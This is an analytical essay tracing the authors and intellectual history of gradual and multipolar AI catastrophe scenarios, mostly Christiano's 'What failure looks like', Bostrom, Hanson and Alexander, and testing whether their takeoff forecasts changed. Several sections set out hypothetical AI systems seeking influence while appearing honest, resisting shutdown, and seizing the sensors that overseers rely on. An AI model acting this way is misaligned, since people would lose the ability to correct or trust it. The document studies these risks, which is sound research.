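# Who wrote the gradual and multipolar AI risk scenarios of 2019 to 2025, and what they had said before about takeoff

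## The question, the terms and how the authors are classified

Researchers who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) often reason through scenarios, step-by-step accounts of how advanced systems could leave humanity extinct or permanently without control of its future. For years the best-known scenario came from *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. The book works out what might happen if one machine quickly became far more intelligent than any human and used its lead to take over the world. Bostrom also discussed other outcomes, but most readers remembered this one.

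From 2019, a different sort of AI risk scenario became widely read, in which there is no single moment when a machine seizes power. In some versions, automated companies trade with one another until no human can steer or stop them. In others, people lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state because AI does the work they used to be needed for. In still others, a small group uses AI to carry out a coup that would once have needed thousands of willing soldiers and officials.

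A common explanation for the change is that researchers stopped expecting AI to leap ahead overnight. This is a claim about particular people, so testing it means using dated papers, blog posts and forum comments to find out who wrote the scenarios, when each author started working on the subject, and what each had said before about the speed of AI progress.

### The basic terms

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In a fast (or discontinuous) takeoff, the jump takes days to months, so weaker systems have little time to change the world first. A laboratory might have an AI as capable as a competent engineer in March and one more capable than every research institute on Earth in May. In a slow (or continuous) takeoff, progress accelerates, but weaker systems transform the economy before the strongest arrive. AI might spend several years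 taking over software, logistics and drug research before anyone builds a superintelligence.

Writers define "slow" takeoff differently, so two authors can use opposite adjectives and expect the same thing. *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group that the researcher Katja Grace ran in 2014, sets out Bostrom's categories: a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely but did not exclude a slow one. A three-year transition is "moderate" in his terms but "slow" to most later writers. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, eventually gave "slow" a numerical definition based on economic growth.

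A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. The usual example is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons after 1945. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a commentary on a 2025 scenario about an AI race, describes the choice facing a country that has the bomb and knows its rival will have one next year. That country can strike now and win, or give up its advantage and live through the Cold War.

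It is much less clear how big a lead would be enough. In the reading group's discussion of this topic, Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), participants disagreed even about the historical cases. One objected that the Soviet Union had survived losing a great deal of territory, troops and industry in 1941 and 1942, so a few atomic bombs might not have defeated it. Another cited the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where a few hundred men brought down empires, and others replied that disease and local allies accounted for much of their success. Grace added that the United States was already a large fraction of the world, and that a small group would have found it far harder to dominate.

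A unipolar outcome has one dominant power and a multipolar outcome has several competing ones. Today's world, with its several nuclear-armed states, is multipolar. A world government with the only army would be unipolar.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. For example, a city might train a system to reduce the number of reported crimes, and the system might discourage people from reporting crimes because that is the easiest way to lower the number.

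### The explanation under test

According to this explanation, early researchers expected a fast takeoff, in which the first system to cross the threshold would surpass every rival before anyone could respond, and its goals would determine the future. Competition between firms, the distribution of power among people and the health of institutions would hardly matter by comparison. Those subjects became worth writing about when researchers came to expect a slower takeoff.

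*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay on worlds with many AIs, gives a recent version of the first half. Its author writes that the classic alignment literature nearly always assumed a singleton, a single power with no rivals, so the only remaining question was whether that one AI had the right goals.

Bostrom supported the step from speed to dominance with a simple model, in which the rate of change in a system's intelligence equals optimisation power (the effort going into improving it) divided by recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving it). After a point he called crossover, most of the effort comes from the system itself rather than from outside, so effort rises with intelligence. If the difficulty stays constant and effort is proportional to intelligence, intelligence grows exponentially.

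Exponential growth alone does not give anyone control of the world, because rivals can grow exponentially too. According to *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, the leader's doubling time must also be much shorter than its lead. If a rival is six months behind on the same curve and capability doubles every week, the leader is ahead by 26 doublings, a factor of about 67 million. If capability doubles every six months, the factor is two. The essay treats the slower case as somewhat more plausible, partly because training a successor model now seems to take three to six months.

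Some people who doubted the premise accepted this inference. In the 2014 discussion, Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability would tend to produce a decisive strategic advantage, but added that he saw little reason to think AI exceptional without such changes. The two sides disagreed about whether the changes would be that fast.

The most careful early account of the shift is by Tom Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, an essay he wrote at the Governance of AI Programme, part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He found three features in the argument of *Superintelligence*:

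1. the source of the danger is the alignment problem, the difficulty of giving an AI the goals we want it to have;
2. AI capabilities make a sharp, discontinuous jump;
3. an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or an equally permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, is therefore likely.

The jump allows one system to gain a decisive strategic advantage. It also rules out solving alignment by trial and error, since there would be no series of slightly weaker systems to learn from. And it makes possible what Bostrom called a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough that it no longer needs to. If progress were gradual, developers would probably catch some clumsier systems trying and failing to deceive them.

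Adamczewski observed that later arguments drop one or more of these features. Christiano and Grace dropped the jump but kept the alignment problem. They argued that even if progress is gradual, misaligned systems spread through the economy could cause human values to lose their influence over the future. Bostrom's scenario requires one AI to be far more capable than all other AIs, while theirs requires only that AIs in general be far more capable than humans. They seemed to leave open whether the result would count as "existential." Other writers dropped the alignment problem as well and pointed to misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes what people value. Adamczewski judged that these risks were rarely existential in scale.

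He also complained that the newer arguments were less developed than the old one, and the gradual version does have an obvious gap. It doesn't explain why people wouldn't fix misaligned systems that arrive while they are still weak. One answer is that a visible fault may still be hard to repair, and a system can be useful enough to keep in service despite it. Much of the later scenario writing is an attempt to develop that answer.

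Adamczewski was classifying arguments, however, and the arguments people make can change without anyone changing their mind. Some readers replied that the boundary of the field had moved instead. In *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin (2021) drew on a poll of leading AI safety and governance researchers. Asked to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, respondents on average gave 16% to a takeover of the *Superintelligence* kind, 34% to two of Christiano's gradual scenarios, 26% to war and misuse, and 25% to everything else. The classic story was by then one among several, but the poll doesn't show whether views had changed, because we don't know what the same respondents would have answered in 2014.

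### Speed, the number of powers, and who is in control

The explanation conflates three separate questions: how fast AI advances, how many powers remain at the end, and whether those powers are humans or machines. Clarke and Martin separated the first two and found published scenarios for every combination. They did not need the third because they defined takeover as AI systems with undesirable goals making the most consequential decisions, which excludes human coups. The last row of the table adds a human coup.

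| Scenario | Speed | Powers at the end | In control |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's | Fast | One | AI |
| Several systems leap ahead together within months and divide up territory ("flash economy") | Fast | Several | AI |
| AI spreads gradually, then one system pulls ahead and defeats the rest ("soft takeoff") | Slow | One | AI |
| Automated companies trade until humans cannot stop them ("production web") | Slow | Several | AI |
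| A few people use AI to seize a state ("AI-enabled coup") | Either | One | Humans |

Takeoff speed affects the number of powers. In a comment under the post, one of its two authors described two extremes. If AI research accelerates while the rest of society keeps its present pace, a one-year lead might be worth what a hundred-year lead is worth now, and the leader could probably dominate. If everything accelerates together, including the rate at which rivals copy each other, a one-year lead becomes as hard to get as a hundred-year lead is today. The truth should lie somewhere in between, so a faster takeoff favours a single winner, though nobody can quantify by how much.

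Takeoff speed and misalignment are even more loosely linked. In 2025 Clara Collier reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on extinction from superintelligence, and *Contra Collier on IABIED* was one of the replies. In the debate that followed, Collier argued that the book's story makes sense only if the first human-level system differs radically from everything before it. Defenders of the book said the case for danger holds even without an explosive takeoff. An author can therefore expect slow progress and still worry mostly about misalignment, or expect an explosive takeoff and worry mostly about who owns the AI systems.

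People can advocate a takeoff speed as well as predict one. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported a proposal for an international deal to spread the development of superintelligence over many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of one. Someone may argue for a slow transition precisely because they expect a fast one, so a policy proposal is poor evidence of a forecast.

### Four possible findings

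If the authors' records are the test, each possible finding should leave its own traces.

- Insiders changed their view of takeoff. There should be an early public statement that expects a fast takeoff, a later one that expects a slow takeoff, and a scenario that follows the change or comes with it. The common explanation needs this pattern.
- Newcomers from governance and policy brought the scenarios with them. Their work on catastrophic AI risk should begin shortly before the scenario, after training in a field such as political science or law, and there should be no old forecast for them to revise.
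- Insiders had long expected gradual or multipolar change. Statements from well before the scenario should already reject the sudden jump or describe many competing AIs. The audience would then have changed more than the authors did.
- The scenario does not depend on takeoff speed. The author should say so, or the mechanism should work at either speed, and the author's own forecast could be anything at all.

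The last finding can hold alongside any of the others, and a text with several authors can fit more than one. Grace's case shows why the dates matter. In 2019, Adamczewski named her among those whose arguments had recently become prominent and did not assume a discontinuity. But five years earlier, in *Superintelligence 6*, she had written of Bostrom's argument for a relatively fast takeoff: "I personally don't think it holds", so on that evidence she had not changed her mind.

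### Choosing the texts and sorting the authors

The cases are widely read texts published between 2019 and 2025 that describe a route to lasting loss of human control or power other than one AI's sudden takeover. The route may end with machines or a handful of people in charge. Because the texts were chosen for their content, they can show where the new scenarios came from, but not that the field gave up the old one, which it plainly did not. For example, *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* counts *AI 2027*, the 2025 race scenario, among the stories in which one AI (or a merged pair) takes everything.

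An insider is an author with at least five years of public work on catastrophic AI risk before the scenario appeared. A newcomer has less than five, so even a professor with two decades in machine learning can be a newcomer. An author counts as having changed their view only if they made two dated public statements that differ on takeoff. Silence does not count as an earlier view, so an author who had said nothing about takeoff is not assumed to have agreed with Bostrom. Because "slow" has meant both three years and a century, the two statements must differ in the course of events the author expected, not just in the adjective used.

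Classifying authors by what they published has weaknesses, because much of the discussion in this field happens in private and publication dates are a poor guide to when people formed their views. *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs* reported that draft articles on AI safety often drew ten times as many comments as a typical public post, some from people who almost never wrote in public. A participant in the same thread said that many drafts came out much later or never, and that he had found a couple of important ones only by accident. Adamczewski finished his essay in February 2019, after a dozen or so colleagues had helped with earlier versions, and published it unrevised in May. A three-month delay makes no difference here, but a delay of three years would, and a researcher who changed sides entirely in private would look like someone who had never said anything.

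The five-year line is arbitrary. An author with four years and eleven months of public work counts as a newcomer, and a line at three or seven years would reclassify some people. Deciding what counts as a first public work also takes judgement, since a forum comment and a journal article suggest very different levels of commitment. For authors near the line, the actual dates are more informative than the label, and any conclusion that would reverse if the line moved by a year deserves little confidence.

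## Gradual and multipolar scenarios before 2019

Most of the main ideas in the scenarios from 2019 onward had already been in print for years. Several of the earlier versions came from people in the AI risk field, including Nick Bostrom, the philosopher most closely associated with the idea of a single all-powerful AI, but one of the most widely read came from outside the field.

### Drifting into dependence

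Bill Joy was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a computer company he had co-founded, when he published *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) in *Wired* magazine. He dated his worry to a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil in autumn 1998 and described himself as a generalist, so he would count as a newcomer.

Joy was most troubled by a passage in Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, quoted from Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's acts criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning. The passage supposes that machines can do everything better than people, and then considers two cases.

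In Kaczynski's first case, people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better. Eventually the decisions that keep society running are too complex for any human to make, and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide." This happens without anyone handing over power or any machine seizing it. In the second case, humans stay in control, but only a tiny elite controls the large systems. Since the elite no longer needs anyone's work, it can kill everyone else, let them die out, or keep them as contented as domestic animals. The first case is very close to what later writers called gradual disempowerment. The second shares the premise of the later coup scenarios, that rulers can do without the population, but Kaczynski's elite already holds power.

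Joy also quoted Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who argued that in a completely free market, robotic industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, and drive up prices. People would die out because they couldn't afford the necessities of life. Moravec thought governments could delay this, perhaps for a long while, by taxing the robots' output.

Joy had no view of takeoff in the later sense. He expected computers to be a million times as powerful by about 2030 as they were in 2000, which might make an intelligent robot possible, and he warned that a breakthrough to self-replicating robots "could come suddenly." The computer designer Danny Hillis told him that the changes would be gradual and people would get used to them, but this did not reassure him. He was less concerned with slow dependence on machines than with things that copy themselves,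 such as engineered germs and nanomachines, and he wanted scientists to give up some lines of research altogether. Critics doubted that anyone could forecast this far ahead. In a reply to the essay, John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid recalled that in the 1950s enthusiasts had promised a nuclear power plant in every home while pessimists expected nuclear apocalypse.

### Bostrom on competition, 2004

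Bostrom published "The Future of Human Evolution" in 2004, ten years before *Superintelligence*. He had been writing about superintelligence since the late 1990s and had surveyed existential risks in 2002. In the 2004 paper, he asks what happens in the long run if technology keeps improving and nobody coordinates the agents who compete to use it.

Bostrom supposed that human minds could be uploaded, meaning run as software, and then copied and modified. In one of his two scenarios, uploads contract out parts of their own thinking. An upload that does arithmetic only when it balances its accounts has no reason to keep the skill if it can rent a better version. If rented modules are better than the uploads' own at every task, the most competitive uploads rent nearly everything, until perhaps nothing conscious is left. In the other scenario, minds stay conscious, but competition eliminates play,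 humour, art and whatever else doesn't help an agent grow, because an agent that spends resources on things it enjoys is outcompeted by one that spends everything on growth.

In 2004 Bostrom concluded that only a singleton could permanently prevent this, because only a single highest authority could change the terms of the competition. A year earlier, in "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence," he had written that the last stage, from human-level AI to superintelligence, might go quickly, so his concern about competing powers did not come from expecting slow progress.

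In *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012), Kaj Sotala cited Bostrom's outsourcers and applied the same logic to AI systems. He compared them to Spiegelman's monsters, strands of viral RNA that lost most of their genes in a laboratory because shorter strands copied faster. He suggested that AI systems with no obligation to respect human life and property might similarly outcompete those that had one, and then recycle human settlements into raw materials.

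### One AI or an economy of them, 2008

In late 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued at length on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about whether there would be one dominant AI or many. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), thought that an AI able to improve its own design could go from obscurity to overwhelming power very quickly, perhaps in days or weeks. Hanson, an economist who had been writing about uploaded minds since 1994, thought that improvements would come from many places and spread through trade and imitation, and that no single project would outgrow the rest of the world combined.

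Hanson argued from economic history. World output doubled roughly every thousand years under farming and every fifteen years or so under industry. Both changes were enormous, yet the people who began them didn't end up owning everything, because others copied them or traded with them. Yudkowsky replied that a few changes to an ape brain had produced a species that went to the Moon. He took this to suggest that an insight into intelligence could be worth more than any amount of accumulated capital, but neither man persuaded the other.

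Hanson rejected a local jump, in which one system leaves everyone else behind, but the growth he described is still fast by most people's standards. He calculated that if the next change in growth resembled the previous ones, the economy would double every few weeks or months. At one doubling a month, output grows about 4,000-fold in a year. In the terms used here, his takeoff is continuous, but much of it could happen within months.

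Hanson was also the first to make part of the competition argument. The research group AI Impacts later listed ten arguments that AI endangers humanity's existence. Under the argument that competition selects for outcomes nobody wants, it named only Hanson, for work from 2001. It also included the objection that nobody knows how AI would affect the many competitive situations in the world, and that some might become less dangerous.

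### The multipolar chapter of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom returned to the subject of competition in 2014, in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, which is about worlds in which no single agent takes over. According to Grace (2015), in *Superintelligence 17*, he assumed in the first part of the chapter that cheap machine substitutes for human workers are introduced quickly, with little regulation and strong property rights.

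Under those conditions wages fall to roughly the cost of running a machine that could do the job, which may be less than a human needs to live. The chapter compares workers to horses, which carriages and ploughs made more useful for centuries until cars and tractors replaced them. The American horse population fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s. Capital, including the AI itself, then earns all the income. People who own some become very rich, and everyone else depends on charity or redistribution. But if every new mind receives a share of a common pool, the minds that copy themselves most will multiply until the shares are tiny, and software can copy itself very fast. Bostrom thought a society could avoid this particular problem by requiring parents to provide for their own offspring.

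In the next part he returned to the outsourcing argument of 2004. Grace's *Superintelligence 18* summarises the end point as an advanced civilisation on Earth "with nobody there to benefit," because minds without consciousness were cheaper workers.

Grace thought another of his scenarios, in which most humans barely get by on small savings, was possible but not especially likely. People with some capital would do well unless it was stolen or their population exploded, and neither risk seemed large to her. She also quoted the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected machines to keep making human work more valuable, though in different jobs. A doctor, for example, might become mostly a coach and friend to rich patients.

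Bostrom took these grim outcomes seriously, but he gave them one chapter of fifteen, about a tenth of the main text. Nearly a third of that chapter is about whether a singleton would form later anyway. A world of competing uploads might invent artificial superintelligence and go through a second takeoff, or its members might unite by treaty. The rest of the book is largely about how one AI might gain control and how to give it acceptable goals.

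The book gives little space to multipolar outcomes, which reflects Bostrom's priorities more than other researchers' beliefs. Grace noted at the time that this "probably doesn't reflect a broader consensus" that a singleton was more likely or more important. She named Hanson as perhaps the most vocal person on the other side.

### Moloch

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog *Slate Star Codex*, brought the competition argument to a much larger audience with "Meditations on Moloch" in July 2014. The essay, named after the god in Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl," collects cases in which people act sensibly but end up with a result they all hate.

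In one of Alexander's examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each could earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so none of them makes a profit. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farm runs one, each earns $700. If one owner switches his filter off, he earns $999 and the others earn $699. The others then have the same incentive to switch theirs off, until all the profits are gone again. This can happen without any owner being wicked or stupid, so replacing the first defector would not help. Alexander found the same pattern in arms races, in Malthusian populations and in firms that must cut pay or go under. He feared that machines that work without people would remove the remaining limits on it, because the need for living workers had so far restricted how far it could go.

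In his most famous essay on competition, Alexander argued that a fast takeoff could end it for good if one AI gained a decisive strategic advantage and shared human values. If several such systems arrived together, he thought humanity's prospects were terrible. His argument was consistent with the classic view of takeoff.

### A company with nobody in it

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a world of "ems", brain emulations made by scanning human brains and running them on computers. Because copying a good worker costs little, wages fall close to what it costs to run an em, and most humans leave the labour market and live off their investments. The economy doubles about once a month. The era might last only a year or two, but an em running at a thousand times human speed would experience a thousand years or more in that time. The book covers the ems' cities, firms and friendships,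 and does not present their world as a catastrophe. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, Hanson had already urged people who dislike such descendants to study their lives in detail before disowning them.

Alexander kept the book's assumptions but removed the ems, who are at least a kind of person. He raised the resulting idea, the "ascended economy," in his *Book Review* of 28 May 2016 and developed it days later in *Ascended Economy?* after readers questioned it.

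Alexander began with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor hopes to improve people's lives, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a bigger yacht, the shareholders are saving for retirement, and a mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to football practice. The company exists to make a profit, but the people around it have other purposes. He then removed these people from the example in stages.

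1. A search algorithm replaces the inventor, robots replace the workers and a business program replaces the chief executive. Each change is profitable, so an ordinary company would make it.
2. An investment fund run by an algorithm becomes the owner.
3. The customers change too. The company now makes batteries for lorries that carry raw materials between other companies.
4. The same thing happens everywhere. Automated banks lend to automated firms, which dig mines, build factories and sell each other robots.

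This economy would show the usual signs of growth, but nothing it produced would be for anyone. The first two stages require only that firms follow their incentives. The third stage is much harder to explain because somebody has to want the batteries, and Alexander himself spent much of the post doubting this stage.

He showed that a closed loop is at least conceivable. One company turns steel into mining robots, another uses mining robots to produce steel, and each accepts the other's product as payment. The pair could expand forever without a human customer. But the first companies sell to people, the next sell to companies that sell to people, and so on, so there should be human demand at the end of every chain and a human investor behind every share. Nobody has a reason to fund a loop that serves no one. The first reader to comment went further, writing that a few million very rich owners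 would still be consumers, and that since the economy could move only as fast as people put AIs in charge, there would be time to do something else.

Alexander thought a loop might still form by accident, as when two pricing algorithms pushed the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million. Purposes might also drift a long way if a hundred layers of companies separated a mine from the nearest human and each layer departed slightly from the purpose of the one below it. If each layer kept 99% of the purpose passed to it, about 37% of the original would be left after a hundred layers.

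People could lose control even if they still owned everything. Alexander imagined a ride-hailing program that takes payment in Bitcoin and pays anyone who lends it computing power. A government could arrest the programmer, but to stop the company it would have to arrest every driver and passenger. If the program were also very intelligent, it would look for ways around any rules. Told to maximise shareholder value, it might do something that killed the shareholders. The danger here is ordinary misalignment, but spread across many companies and brought about by the market instead of a laboratory accident.

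Alexander did not believe this scenario would happen. He expected superintelligence to "explode while still in the lab" before anyone could build an economy around it. He thought the scenario would follow if Hanson were right that AI is hard, growth is fast and no intelligence explosion is near. He added that such a world might even be better for alignment research, since people would see the trouble coming. Alexander left open whether humanity ends up rich, irrelevant or dead. Andrew Critch, who credited him with the term in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), chose the outcome in which humanity dies.

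### The state of the idea in early 2019

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* appeared in January 2019 as a report of the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. Drexler was best known for *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book on nanotechnology that Joy had reread with dismay. In it, Drexler had warned that advanced technology would free states from needing workers, and that a totalitarian state might then get rid of its people.

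Drexler's 2019 report replaces the single AI agent with many services, each doing a limited task such as translating a text or designing a chip. Some of these tasks are parts of AI research, so services that help build better services can speed up progress enormously, even though no single system rewrites itself. Drexler called this the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, so he too treated the speed of progress and the number of systems as separate questions. He was mainly disputing the classic scenario. He discussed misuse and disruption but didn't write a story of how a world of services goes wrong.

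Hardly anyone had written such a story at length, at least as a forecast. Kaczynski's passage is a few paragraphs long. Hanson wrote a book about a multipolar world but didn't regard it as a disaster. Alexander described a multipolar disaster but thought it wouldn't happen. Christiano argued in 2014 that people could lose control simply because machines would make better decisions. None of the earlier texts follows a recognisable modern economy, with its courts, regulators and machine-learning companies, all the way to a permanent loss of human control.

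Later writers still had plenty to add, but they didn't need a new forecast of takeoff to do it. Bostrom and Alexander described the dangers of competition while expecting, or at least taking very seriously, a rapid leap by one system. Hanson had always rejected such a leap. If anything changed after 2019, it may have been the amount of detail, the size of the audience or the kind of person the field listened to.

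## Paul Christiano's scenarios, 2014 to 2021

On 17 March 2019, Paul Christiano posted *What failure looks like* on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI risk researchers debate. He was then working on alignment at the AI company OpenAI. The post describes how a society with ordinary companies, police forces and legislatures permanently loses control of its future.

Christiano thought failure would probably look different from what he called the stereotyped picture, in which one malicious system takes over by surprise. His account has two parts, and both assume that people have failed at intent alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their users want.

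### Optimising for what people can measure

A political campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works best. This method can't help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick test shows whether he reached the right answer. Similarly, Christiano wrote that it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to raise the life satisfaction people report than to help them live well.

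Machine learning tries a huge number of strategies and does more of what succeeds, so it helps much more with goals where success can be measured quickly. Institutions already favour such goals, and Christiano expected AI to strengthen that preference.

In this scenario, people give AI systems proxies, measurable stand-ins for what they care about. A company's proxy for serving its customers is profit, and a police force might use the number of complaints and how safe people say they feel. At first the proxies work. Then the systems become good enough to raise the score in ways nobody wanted. Companies manipulate customers and capture their regulators, and police forces hide their failures and suppress complaints. Investors still own their shares and try to use the profits to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

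For a while people notice these problems, choose better proxies and ban the worst abuses. But as the economy grows more complicated, the faults become too hard for unaided humans to find and fix. They hand that job to AI systems too, which pursue a measurable goal of their own. Eventually, any large reform has to overcome millions of optimisers all working against it.

In the scenario Christiano called "going out with a whimper," there may never be a day when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. People really do get richer for some time, and a country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Educated people disagree about whether the AI systems' purposes are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

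Some readers saw little here that was specific to AI. Tobias Baumann commented that organisations have always chased what they can measure, and that a generally intelligent system should also be able to pursue vaguer goals. Christiano agreed that AI need not have this problem. He was describing what he thought was most likely to go wrong with machine learning in particular, because so much of it consists of trying things and repeating what works.

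### Influence-seeking and the cascade

The second half of the post is about systems that want influence. Training searches through a vast number of policies, or ways of behaving, and keeps the ones that score well. A policy that wants influence will also score well if it understands its situation, because it needs a good score to be used. In a later comment, Christiano gave the example of a policy that wants paperclips in the very distant future. It could work out that it needs a good score now to get paperclips later, and training would select it for that score.

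Christiano said he didn't know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. Many different goals give a system a reason to do so, while the goal its developers intended is a narrow target. But training changes policies gradually, so a system might learn roughly the right goal before it is clever enough to pretend to have it. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

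Such systems are hard to remove once they exist. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to gain influence. Inspectors can catch a system only while they can outthink it. If AI systems are smarter than people, the inspectors must be AI systems too, and they are selected in the same way.

The breakdown then happens in stages.

1. Influence-seeking systems make themselves useful. They earn money for their owners, give sensible advice and look harmless.
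2. Now and then one fails badly. An automated company takes the money and runs, or a law enforcement system resists when people try to shut it down. People fix these small failures, and if they do it well, they may never get a medium-sized failure that would alarm everyone.
3. Society comes to depend on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. The incentives change at this point, because a system may gain more from a catastrophe than from continuing to cooperate with human institutions.
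4. A war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster causes a few systems to fail. Their failure makes conditions stranger for other systems, which fail as well, and frightened people make things worse.

Accidents and wars can cause similar destruction, but Christiano thought that after this kind of catastrophe the survivors would share the world with powerful influence-seeking systems and probably couldn't get rid of them. He called this "going out with a bang." It could also happen quietly, for example if military leaders issued an order and found that the automated forces ignored it.

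Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, doubted the third stage. He argued that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should police one another. He added that every head of government could in principle launch a coup at the same moment, but nobody expects this. Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to the forum, answered that something similar had happened in China's warlord era, when many commanders seized power without much coordination. When Ngo later reread the post, he found it too vague about which shocks would be unrecoverable and lowered his confidence in it.

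Both halves are misalignment stories. The AI systems pursue proxies in the first half and influence in the second, and no human planned either outcome. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later argued that even a slow takeoff can leave one project dominant, pointed out that the second half closely follows Bostrom's treacherous turn. The main change is that many AI systems across society turn on people, instead of a single system. Christiano eventually classed the catastrophic version of the first half as misaligned power-seeking too, because he thought such power-seeking was the main way the problem would become permanent.

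"None of the concerns in this post are novel," Christiano wrote near the top. He also said that with a fast enough takeoff his expectations would "start to look more like the caricature," because AI would not have time to spread through the economy. He thought the same basic problems would still occur, but inside one laboratory.

### Robot armies and other objections

Carl Shulman, a researcher who had influenced Christiano's early thinking about AI and growth, complained that the wording misled people. A Vox article had presented the first half as a story about human irrelevance, with no violent takeover. Shulman thought readers needed to understand that in either half AI systems would end up controlling military force, and that humanity could not then win a fight even if it were united.

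Christiano accepted that he had been unclear about the end state. He had meant "influence" to include control of the military. But he defended emphasizing the earlier period, because by the time robots are killing people it is far too late to do anything. He also thought it much easier to build an AI that avoids killing people than one with the right goals, so readers who pictured robot armies would underestimate the problem.

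He then added that he expected potentially catastrophic AI to arrive only shortly before the singularity, the point at which technological change becomes almost unimaginably fast. If someone has built a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures most of a star's energy) by 2050, he wrote, it isn't clear that anyone really cares what happened in 2048 and 2049. He called the first half of the post, which is the best-known story of slow decline, "misleading" in this respect, and estimated that a robot takeover might follow within about a year.

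Shulman also doubted that the in-between world described in the first half could last. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo the damage, but if they had lost the power to undo it, they would soon lose nearly everything else. The only lasting mixture he could imagine was geographical, for instance if AI systems took over the United States and China while Japan's AI systems stayed under human control.

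Part of this disagreement was about how well things would go overall. Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe, so he considered the most realistic failures to be near misses, in which people had already prevented the crudest failures. Shulman reminded him that he had earlier warned that an AI trained to make the world look good on camera might tamper with the cameras. Christiano replied that weaker AI systems would notice early signs of tampering, and that this defence would break down only quite late.

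Wei Dai objected more broadly that no single story can cover most of the risk. He suggested that AI-driven persuasion might leave everyone effectively insane, or that automated companies might merge much more easily than human ones, until a single AI ran a country's whole economy and then betrayed everyone. He also found the stereotyped catastrophe plausible, and worried that readers would remember a vivid alternative as the only danger.

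Christiano answered that rapid takeoff and merging companies would make his scenario worse without changing its outline. He expected continuous progress, but he had also chosen a scenario close to business as usual so that readers who doubted a fast takeoff could not dismiss the whole risk on that ground.

### The second story, April 2021

Christiano returned to the problem of cameras and measurement in "Another (outer) alignment failure story." Outer alignment means choosing a training goal that captures what people want, and inner alignment means getting the trained system to pursue that goal. The story mostly leaves inner alignment aside, so it develops the first half of the 2019 post more than the second.

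AI systems gradually take over factories, investment and defence. After each failure, people sensibly improve the oversight, which is mostly done by other AI systems. But the overseers still judge by what people would see and approve of, and as the machinery becomes harder to understand, things that look good to people are less likely to be good. Eventually the systems take control of the sensors and records that people use to judge them, and people can no longer correct anything.

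Christiano did not offer this story as his central forecast. In it, he made alignment harder and society more competent than he expected them to be. The story resembles Andrew Critch's production web scenario, published about a week earlier, though Christiano thought that scenario was also mainly a failure of alignment.

### Essays from 2013 and 2014

Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and went on to alignment research at OpenAI, according to an interview by the podcast host Daniel Filan (2021). He had begun working in the field before he joined OpenAI, so he was not new to it in March 2019.

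In a comment under the 2019 post, Zack M. Davis traced the post's first half to Christiano's 2013 essay "Why Might the Future Be Good?" As Davis described it, Christiano also imagined the whole economy taking off together in that essay, and asked how humane it would remain before its values became fixed. Christiano's answer then was mostly hopeful.

The next spring, Christiano (2014) suggested in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* that AI could make the distribution of wealth much more permanent. Who was rich a thousand years ago has had little predictable effect on the world today. But AI systems can share their owners' values, which heirs often don't, and can pass those values on to the systems they build. Whoever holds resources soon after human-level AI arrives may therefore shape the world for a very long time.

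These dates put Christiano close to the five-year threshold for an insider when he published *What failure looks like*. Counting from 2013, he had at least five years and two months of public work, which makes him an insider. Counting from his post on capital of 14 May 2014, he had four years and ten months, slightly too little to qualify. By the 2021 story, he was an insider on either count.

Christiano made his views on takeoff clear as early as 23 August 2014, in *Three impacts of machine intelligence* (Christiano, 2014). He gave human-level AI more than a one-in-five chance of arriving in his lifetime and predicted that economic growth would then rise at least tenfold, human wages would fall very far, and human values would no longer be the only goals shaping the future. He wrote that "none of these changes are likely to occur in discrete jumps."

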